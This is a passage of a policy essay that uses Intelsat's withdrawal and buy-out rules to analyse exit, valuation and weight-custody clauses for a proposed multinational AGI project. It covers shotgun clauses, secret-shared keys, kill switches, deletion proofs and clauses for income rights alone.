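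A departing member lost its votes on the day its notice arrived, but it still had to help pay for contracts that Intelsat had already authorised. If M left with a 3 per cent share, its stake would be worth $15 million, and it would owe $6 million towards the $200 million of new satellites. Intelsat would repay the $21 million with interest, over the period in which the other members got their capital back, or faster if the board chose. Intelsat paid departing members out of revenue, after covering running costs and repaying the remaining members' capital, but before paying those members a return on it.

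M would also stay liable for claims arising from what Intelsat did before M gave notice, but not from what it did afterward. A rule like that would have helped John Valinote, who sold his half of Omnibus and then lost $100,000 on an old guarantee, provided the guarantee counted as one of the company's debts.

M kept access to the service. The treaty required Intelsat to charge every user the same rate for the same kind of service, and the board could set terms for non-member users. A state that left could therefore expect to keep making satellite calls at the same price. It mainly lost its say in decisions and any claim to a value above cost.

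The Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, gave notice in September 1976 and left Intelsat that December. The People's Republic of China, which considered the other government's signature illegal, joined in August 1977. Both governments claimed to represent China, and one replaced the other without either having to buy the other's stake.

### Why nobody could force a sale

Intelsat's rules made members trade shares with one another. If a member's use rose, it had to buy a larger share unless other members volunteered to take the increase, and if its use fell, it normally had to sell. But no member could choose the timing, the price or which member to buy from. A state that wanted a larger share had to use the system more or take up increases that others had declined, and it could not hold more than 40 per cent of the votes however much it used the system.

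Leaving Intelsat worked a little like exercising a put option against the whole organisation, because the remaining members took over the leaver's share in proportion to their own shares. They had no matching call option, since they could expel a member for breaking its obligations but not to acquire its stake.

The 1973 changeover raised a harder case, because states that had joined in 1964 might refuse the new treaty. An article headed "Buy-Out" covered them. Intelsat had to offer each such state a share of the book value equal to its old quota, less its debts, and pay within 90 days if the state accepted. If they still disagreed about the sum after a year, Intelsat set the money aside as a standing offer, and the state could ask for arbitration if both sides accepted the tribunal. Intelsat already owned the satellites by then, so a dispute over the price could not hold up the service.

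### When members wanted different things

Members that disagreed about what to build could build separately. Intelsat could pay for special satellites from common funds only if every member agreed. Otherwise, the members that wanted the satellites paid for and owned them.

The interim agreement had not allowed regional systems, and the United States wanted to keep that rule. Under the 1973 treaty, a member planning its own international system had to consult the Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote. The Assembly considered whether the new system would interfere with Intelsat's satellites or do Intelsat "significant economic harm". It had six months to answer and could only make recommendations. Systems built solely for national security were exempt from the treaty.

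Regional systems such as Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat competed with Intelsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took its telephone traffic between fixed points in the 1990s. According to Forethought, this competition undid the arrangement by forcing Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries. Its rule of equal prices meant it had to make the same cuts in poorer countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to court developing countries with satellites. After most rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat, it became a private company in 2001.

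The states kept a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, to hold the company to its public-service duties. ITSO (2006) asked the American telecoms regulator to write those duties into Intelsat's licences and to bind any successor that used the orbital positions the states regarded as their common heritage. ITSO later lost some of these positions. Its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) describes one case in which the government responsible for registering a position asked to cancel it four days before a treaty amendment protecting such positions took effect. In May 2025, ITSO's members were still assessing its relationship with the company, which was then joining the satellite operator SES, according to ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025). States that sold a joint AI model to a company and kept only a right of supervision would similarly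 depend on the government that licensed it.

### How far this would work for an AI model

Stakes that follow use would suit the commercial side of a joint AI project, since a data centre can meter how much each state uses a model. Small yearly trades also limit the loss from a wrong price. Suppose Intelsat, with a book value of $500 million, had really been worth $1,500 million. M would have lost $20 million by selling its 2 per cent for $10 million instead of $30 million. A partner forced to sell a half share at the same price would have lost $500 million.

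A price that far off would also encourage cheating. Suppose members pay a total of $150 million in charges over the six months used to set shares. A state with 3 per cent could raise its share to 5 per cent by buying about $3 million of extra service, even if it ran the model on pointless tasks. It could then buy the extra 2 per cent for $10 million when it was worth $30 million. Intelsat's members had little to gain from this because satellites cost a known amount and lost value on a schedule, whereas an AI model can become worth far more or far less than it cost within months.

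Exit at book value fails if each member has a copy of the weights. Suppose five states each pay 20 to train a model, so its book value is 100 when training ends. If A leaves then and collects 20, it keeps the model for free, and the other four have now paid 25 each. B has more reason to leave than A did, because it would collect 25. If the others leave in turn, the last member will have paid 100 for a model that all five hold. Intelsat paid departing members slowly and out of revenue. Doing the same here would weaken the incentive to leave, but revenue would shrink as states ran their own copies instead of paying fees.

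If one organisation kept the weights, as in the design borrowed from Urenco, and members paid only to use the model, a state that left would take only what its engineers had learned. Intelsat's members also learned a good deal, because they could use its technical information free of charge in connection with its system and on fair terms for other purposes. In the early years, though, a member that wanted its own satellites still needed an American rocket, because the United States was the only member with launchers. Control of advanced chips might similarly restrain a state that left an AI project, as long as it couldn't make them or buy them elsewhere.

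Members could probably accept book value because nobody's security depended on Intelsat. Their armed forces had separate systems, and a state that left could still buy the service. Suppose M's 5 per cent share of an AI project is worth 25 on the books, but access to the model is worth 300 to M because its cyber defences rely on it. A payment of 25 wouldn't make up for losing access. The other members could promise to keep selling M access, but M would be sending its military queries to a project run by governments it had just fallen out with.

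States would also be slower to give up their vetoes over a frontier AI model than over Intelsat. A government that lost a vote on Intelsat's budget or its next satellite could accept the result, but the governments behind Urenco, whose technology can make material for bombs, insisted on unanimity.

Forethought, which offers Intelsat as a template for an AI project, accepts that AI will matter more to armed forces than satellites did, but thinks a project with few members is still feasible. A small group of allies would trust each other more and might rarely need an exit. But if one left to train its own model, the others would have more to fear than Intelsat had from Eutelsat. Eutelsat took some of Intelsat's customers, whereas a rival AI project could give another state a weapon, and a recommendation from an assembly would not stop the project.

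## The clauses applied to a proposed international AI project

The philosopher William MacAskill's plan for a jointly owned AI project, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), borrows Intelsat's weighted voting but leaves out Intelsat's rules for departing members. MacAskill defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. But it specifies the shares, the votes and the sites of the data centres, so we can work out what a buy-sell clause would do.

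### Nine founders and no exit

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. A further 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack members or train large models without the project's permission. Other countries and companies could buy the last 23 per cent in stages, as the project needed money for bigger training runs. Companies would receive a share of the profits but have no votes.

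The project would hire one or more AI companies to build its models, and members would stop training frontier models on their own. Half the compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill adds two safeguards against an American takeover. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree.

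The other states would hold at most 48 per cent of the votes, so the United States could settle most questions alone by simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what limits to put on its behaviour. The United States could block any of these decisions, and so could any four of the other founders together. A deadlock would therefore usually set the United States against four or more allies over how to use a model.

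The draft treaty at the end of the note drops the second test and requires only two thirds of the votes. If only the founders' shares carried votes at first, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78 per cent. Until other countries bought in, it could pass every decision alone and the other founders would have no veto, so the project could not deadlock.

The draft covers joining, good standing, enforcement and amendments, but it has no article on withdrawal or on buying out a member. The arrangement is meant to be interim, and the members must replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice. A founder that left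 would have no agreed claim to the money it put in, and nothing in the draft would oblige it to return its part of the weights.

### What governments have built so far

No government project like this seems to exist yet. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states will be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory. The French presidency puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, roughly a thousandth of the $1 trillion that Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade. The states are also considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, enough to run about 11,400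 chips continuously. The launch statement doesn't settle the licences for the laboratory's models and weights, so it isn't yet clear what a departing state could take with it.

MacAskill's founders have done less together. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which deals with supply chains and sets up working groups (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). In September, 22 political leaders, including those of Australia, Canada and Germany, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible UN body to set standards. They proposed to supervise models rather than own one, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list the United States or Britain among the signatories.

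The United States would have to provide most of the money, and it has been hostile to shared control. In September 2025 the American official Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*. MacAskill expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close.

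Other proposals have less need to plan for a separation. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a project that the US government alone would control, so there would be no partner to buy out. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) replaces the joint project with companies whose shares any investor could sell, so no special exit would be needed.

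### The clauses at $10 billion per 1 per cent

Suppose MacAskill's project is worth $1 trillion. Buying out the United States, with 52 per cent, would then cost $520 billion, and buying out an average other founder, with 1.875 per cent, would cost about $19 billion. The US federal government could buy out all eight other founders for $150 billion, about 2 per cent of the roughly $7 trillion it spends each year.

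Germany's federal government spends roughly $600 billion a year and Canada's a little over $400 billion, so neither could buy the American stake without help. New Zealand's government spends around $85 billion. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment get a seat on the project's board, and a stake of that size would cost New Zealand about an eighth of its yearly budget.

Shotgun clauses suit two owners, so suppose the eight smaller founders act as one and can raise $200 billion in the time allowed. The United States names a price for each 1 per cent, and the eight must either sell their 15 per cent or buy the American 52 per cent at that price. At $3.9 billion, they would need $203 billion to buy, which is more than they can raise. They would therefore have to sell their stake, worth $150 billion, for about $58 billion.

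Letting the eight name the price doesn't help them. The United States might choose to sell, so they can't go above $3.8 billion without risking a purchase they can't pay for. At that price the United States buys their stake for about $58 billion. A Texas shoot-out, with sealed bids, ends the same way, because the eight can't bid more than $3.8 billion and the United States can outbid them. Their bid would also be hard to keep secret if eight parliaments had to approve the money.

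A single founder would do much worse. If an average founder faces the United States alone and can raise $40 billion, the United States can name a price of $0.8 billion per 1 per cent and buy the founder's stake, worth $19 billion, for $1.5 billion.

Put and call options avoid these prices because an expert sets the value. The table shows what each clause would do.

| Clause | Who pays whom | Who owns the project afterwards |
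|---|---|---|
| Shotgun, whoever proposes | The United States pays the eight about $58 billion | The United States |
| Sealed bids | The United States pays the eight about $58 billion | The United States |
| Call by the United States | The United States pays the eight $150 billion | The United States |
| Put by one average founder | The other founders pay it $19 billion | The other eight founders |
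| Put by the United States | The eight pay the United States $520 billion | The eight, if they can find $65 billion each |

The other founders could afford to buy out one small founder that exercised a put. If they paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about $15 billion and the rest about $0.5 billion each. A put by the United States would be ruinous for most of the others, so it would work mainly as a threat, though they might be able to pay over ten years, at an average of $6.5 billion each a year.

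A smaller project such as EFAI would have much less trouble with money, because any of its seven members could find €1 billion to buy out the others. The treaty could also set a minimum price or let the buyer pay over several years. Both terms would have helped Ukraine when it was selling its share of the Black Sea Fleet.

But a fair price doesn't achieve one of MacAskill's main aims, which is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the United States pays the full $150 billion, the eight get their money back and the United States controls the project alone. Among the clauses that give one side the whole project, only a put held by the United States could prevent this, and the United States would have to choose to leave.

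### What the buyer would hold

A buyer would get title to the project's assets, including the seller's part of the weights and its kill switch, but would have to enforce that title against governments that hold some of those assets on their territory.

Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, would let the founders lock the weights so that any six of the nine could open them. For example, if the secret is the number 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it, the person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The first holder gets the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, so two holders can calculate its value at x = 0, which is 7. One holder can't work out the secret alone, because a line can be drawn from a single point to any value at x = 0.

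If six holders are needed, the line becomes a curve that takes at least six points to determine. Real systems also use a form of arithmetic that ensures a single part reveals nothing about the secret. The founders would encrypt the weights with a short key and split the key in this way, because a key is much easier to handle than a model.

If the parts of the key change hands with the shares, a shotgun clause gives the United States a cheap way to unlock the weights. The United States has one part and needs five more. At the expert's valuation, five average founders' stakes would cost $94 billion. If the United States used the clause against five founders in turn, each with $40 billion and no help from the others, it would pay at most $7.5 billion in total. It could then unlock the weights without the consent of the three other founders that still held shares.

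The treaty should therefore cancel a departing founder's part of the key instead of selling it. The remaining eight founders could encrypt the weights with a new key and divide that key among themselves, but this protects only the newly encrypted file. If somebody kept the old file, six holders who kept their old parts could still open it, so the holders would also have to prove that they had destroyed those parts.

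Kill switches cause a similar problem. A seller that keeps its switch can shut down a project it no longer owns, but if it hands the switch over, the remaining owners lose a check on the buyer. A footnote to the plan notes that the United States might refuse shared kill switches and suggests that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those. That would simplify separation, because each founder would leave with hardware it already controlled.

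A buyout would not move the data centres. Suppose the project has spent $600 billion of its $1 trillion on chips and buildings, with $300 billion's worth in the United States and the rest in the other eight founding countries. If the eight bought out the United States, half of those chips and buildings would still be on American soil. If the United States was the buyer, it would own $300 billion's worth on the territory of the other eight.

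The eight would then have a strong reason to disobey a shotgun clause, because they would receive $58 billion but have to give up data centres worth $300 billion. American courts could not make them hand the buildings over. Without needing a buy-sell clause, the United States could respond by cutting off software and replacement chips, and the eight could cut off the chipmaking equipment that American companies need.

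The companies that built the models are also likely to stay in one country. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. The first two are American and the third belongs to an American company. Even if the American government had sold its stake, their engineers would know how to train the next model, and the companies would remain subject to American law.

Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that the US government shut down Anthropic's model Fable 5 because of domestic worries about cybersecurity, and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. Allies lost access to the model, although the action wasn't aimed at them. Leicht criticizes the policy and argues that some states should build their own frontier models. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, made a similar complaint about the United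 States and China, according to Income Magazine's *Opt giganți industriali europeni s-au angajat la Paris în proiecte*.

Bostrom recounts that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 to share the results of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and to continue full cooperation after the war until both sides agreed to end it. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off, and Britain then developed its own bomb at great expense. A buy-sell clause might have got Britain some money, but not the technology. British scientists could reconstruct much of what Britain had lost because they had worked on the project.

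### Deleting the model

A seller could secretly keep the weights, so a buyer would want proof that the seller had deleted them. Cryptographers have a way for a device to prove that it has wiped its memory. An inspector sends the device as much random data as it can hold, then asks for all of it back. If the device returns everything, it has no room left for anything else.

The method works only on a device whose capacity the inspector knows and which can't use another machine. It can't show that nobody copied the weights beforehand. Even a very large model probably takes up only a few terabytes, which would fit on a handful of pocket-sized drives, so inspectors could check every data centre in a country and still miss a copy.

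Monitoring chips may be easier than searching for a copied model file, because the copy is useless without compute. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project develop ways to verify international limits on AI, including controls built into chips. A large training run would be easier to detect with these methods than a copied model in use, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A state that wanted its copy for a few cyber operations might need only a small, hidden cluster.

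A penalty could make up for weak inspection, but it would have to be very large. Suppose the whole project is worth 100, a copy of the model is worth 60 to the seller, and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding the copy. The penalty would have to be above 600 to deter the seller, who would expect to lose only a tenth of it on average. Withholding money from the sale price could therefore never be enough. Even with a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be above 120, which is still more than the project is worth.

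A copied model soon becomes obsolete when competitors keep releasing better ones, but the project MacAskill proposes would forbid members to train frontier models elsewhere. Only the project's own progress would make a departing state's copy obsolete, and a deadlock might have stopped that progress. A copy that could do AI research would also take longer to become obsolete, since it might help the departing state build its successor.

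One rule in the draft treaty would limit this. A country that trains a model without permission using more than a set amount of computing loses its good standing and is shut out of AI-related trade. For a founder that had left, the rule would work like the ban on competition that bound Siemens, but with no end date. It would not apply to a state that only ran an old copy of the model.

Split custody is a better answer than deletion, because a state that never had a complete copy has nothing to delete. But someone has to unlock the weights to use them, and while the model is running, the whole model is in the memory of chips in some country's data centre. Some chips can keep the data they are processing encrypted, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken such protections, and the host state always has that access. Cryptographic methods can also let several parties compute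 together without any of them seeing the weights, but these are still far too slow for a frontier model. Split custody therefore protects a model in storage much better than one in daily use.

The owners can't avoid these problems by dividing the model, since part of the weights is useless. Giving each of the nine founders a complete copy would let each act alone, but it would also give thieves more chances. If each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance a year of losing its copy to thieves, the yearly risk that at least one copy is stolen is 5 per cent with one holder, almost 10 per cent with two and 37 per cent with nine.

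The founders could instead use the joint model to train smaller ones that lack its most dangerous abilities, and give one to each departing state. This would suit states that wanted the model for civilian work but not those that wanted it for defence. A departing state might also be able to train the missing abilities back into its model.

### Shares that any state can sell

Bostrom would avoid the joint project. He wants one or several companies to build AGI, with shareholders from around the world and a government setting the rules. He thinks today's AI industry already resembles this arrangement. In the most complete version, a single American corporation lists its shares, and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, may buy them. He suggests limiting each country's stake, perhaps to 20 per cent.

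A state that wanted to leave would sell its shares on the stock exchange. The market would set a price every trading day, and no partner would have to raise $520 billion. The seller would never have held the weights, so it would have nothing to delete. Bostrom points out that private investors could provide the money, while many governments might struggle to pay for their share of an organisation like Intelsat. But if a state sold 20 per cent of a trillion-dollar company in a few weeks, the price would fall, and other investors would wonder what it knew.

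Bostrom argues that shares are also safer than a treaty claim. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides a treaty and leaves the foreign partner no legal remedy. But the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and this protects foreign shareholders too. By this argument, a buy-sell clause in a treaty with the United States would protect a foreign partner less than ordinary shares would.

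Bostrom admits that governments can freeze foreign assets in a crisis, and the TikTok law showed that Congress can also force a foreign owner to sell. In Bostrom's full model, the United States would promise not to force foreign shareholders to sell. But his objection to treaties would also apply to that promise, unless the Constitution protected it.

Bostrom's proposed company could have several classes of shares. In his example, all three classes share in the profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. If the company issued 1,000 million class A shares, 50 million class B and 1 million class C, the class C holders would get about 0.1 per cent of the profits and 40 per cent of the votes. He suggests that anyone might buy class A shares, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could hold the other two classes.

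Dividing the shares this way lets a state sell its claim to profits to almost any buyer. The most important shares, class C, would again require clearance, so a state could offer them only to approved buyers, as Urenco's owners could.

Bostrom's proposal deals with deadlock mainly by letting a company's managers and majority shareholders decide what it does, and the host government decide what it may sell. A foreign state that loses a vote on military use can sell its shares immediately, but the AI will be just as dangerous to it as before, and it will no longer have a vote. Bostrom accepts that the American government might restrict sales of the best models abroad, and that rivals such as China might run their own projects even if they owned shares, although he thinks a share in the profits might make them less anxious to race.

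To reassure foreign investors, Bostrom suggests putting some data centres and weights outside the host country and giving other states keys to a remote switch. If nine states held keys and the data centres ran only while at least four of them sent a signed message, it would take six states to stop the company. These protections would bring back much of what makes a joint project hard to leave, since a host would again have hardware and copies of the weights on its soil, and shareholders might quarrel over the keys.

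### A clause for income rights alone

The founders of a joint project could trade shares in its earnings without trading control of the model. The treaty could put the earnings in a separate company, as in the design borrowed from Urenco, and let the founders buy and sell shares only in that company. Only cleared members could buy. An auditor would value the shares every quarter, and no owner could name a price below 80 per cent of the latest valuation. Sales would not change who holds the weights, parts of the key, kill switches or votes on major decisions.

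Suppose the clause covers only the right to income from fees, worth $400 billion, and the rest of the project's $1 trillion value lies in what the model does for national security. Each 1 per cent of the income is then worth $4 billion. The eight smaller founders can still raise $200 billion, so the United States has to name a price of $3.9 billion per 1 per cent to keep them from buying its share. At that price they get about $58 billion for shares worth $60 billion. When the clause covered the whole project, the American stake was worth much more, so being able to raise the same $200 billion got them little more than a third of their shares' value.

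The price floor protects a founder on its own. An average founder with $40 billion could not afford the American share at any permitted price, so the United States could name the minimum of $3.2 billion. The founder would receive $6 billion for a share worth $7.5 billion. It would lose $1.5 billion, compared with $17 billion without these rules.

| Condition for a fair buy-out | Clause for the whole project | Clause for income rights alone |
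|---|---|---|
| Comparable means | The eight must find $520 billion | The eight must find about $200 billion, and a floor limits the damage |
| A known value | States hide what the model is worth to their armed forces | An auditor can check the fees |
| Buyers acceptable to all | Perhaps none | Every founder |
| A complete transfer | The seller may keep a copy | The seller gives up a payment |
| No harm to the seller | The buyer may get the model to itself | The locks stay as they were |
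| Enforcement | The host state can refuse | The company pays the buyer instead of the seller |

The clause is especially easy to enforce, since the company can carry out a sale by changing the list of people it pays. A host government could still freeze payments, so the treaty could divide the accounts among banks in several countries. Valuation would be harder than the table indicates if members paid most of the fees themselves, because a member could lower the price by using the model less before a sale.

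Such a clause would most likely be used in a disagreement about money. MacAskill thinks that the project might eventually need as much as $10 trillion, and an average founder would then owe about $188 billion to keep its 1.875 per cent. A government that couldn't pay, or didn't believe in the next training run, could sell its income rights and get something back. The buyers would have to be other founders, and if none wanted the rights, the project would need a rule for buying them at the floor price.

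But disagreements about money rarely cause a deadlock in this project, because the United States can win an ordinary vote on its own. Those votes leave no tie to break, so the clause would only give an outvoted founder a way out. Ties arise over major decisions, and only two of the nine kinds listed in the draft treaty are mainly about money: which company gets the contract, and whether a private company may sell the project's inventions. The others include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, which countries are in good standing and how to enforce the treaty.

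Suppose four founding states refuse to let the American armed forces use a new model. If one of them sells the United States only its income rights, it keeps its vote and the refusal stands. Selling its vote as well would break the tie, but it would also allow the military use that the four were trying to prevent.

A founder that has sold its income but kept its vote might also misuse the vote. Suppose a new model would earn the project $50 billion. A founder with 1.875 per cent of the income would lose about $0.9 billion by blocking the model, while a founder that had sold its income would lose nothing. Four such founders could block the model until the others paid them. But votes on safety and military use are not supposed to depend on profit, and a government with no money at stake may judge those questions better. The treaty could reduce the temptation by banning payments for votes, though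 a payment in the form of a trade deal would be hard to detect.

For some deadlocks, the best rule may be to leave the model locked. MacAskill thinks even a few months' pause could be very valuable while AI is improving quickly, so four founders that delay a deployment may be doing what the plan intends.

A pause lasts only as long as the United States prefers keeping the model locked to starting again alone. If it left, it would still have its engineers and the half of the project's compute on its territory, and no exit clause would require it to pay. The eight could make leaving harder by withholding the equipment that chip factories need, but the United States might leave anyway if a rival outside the project were close to building a similar model.
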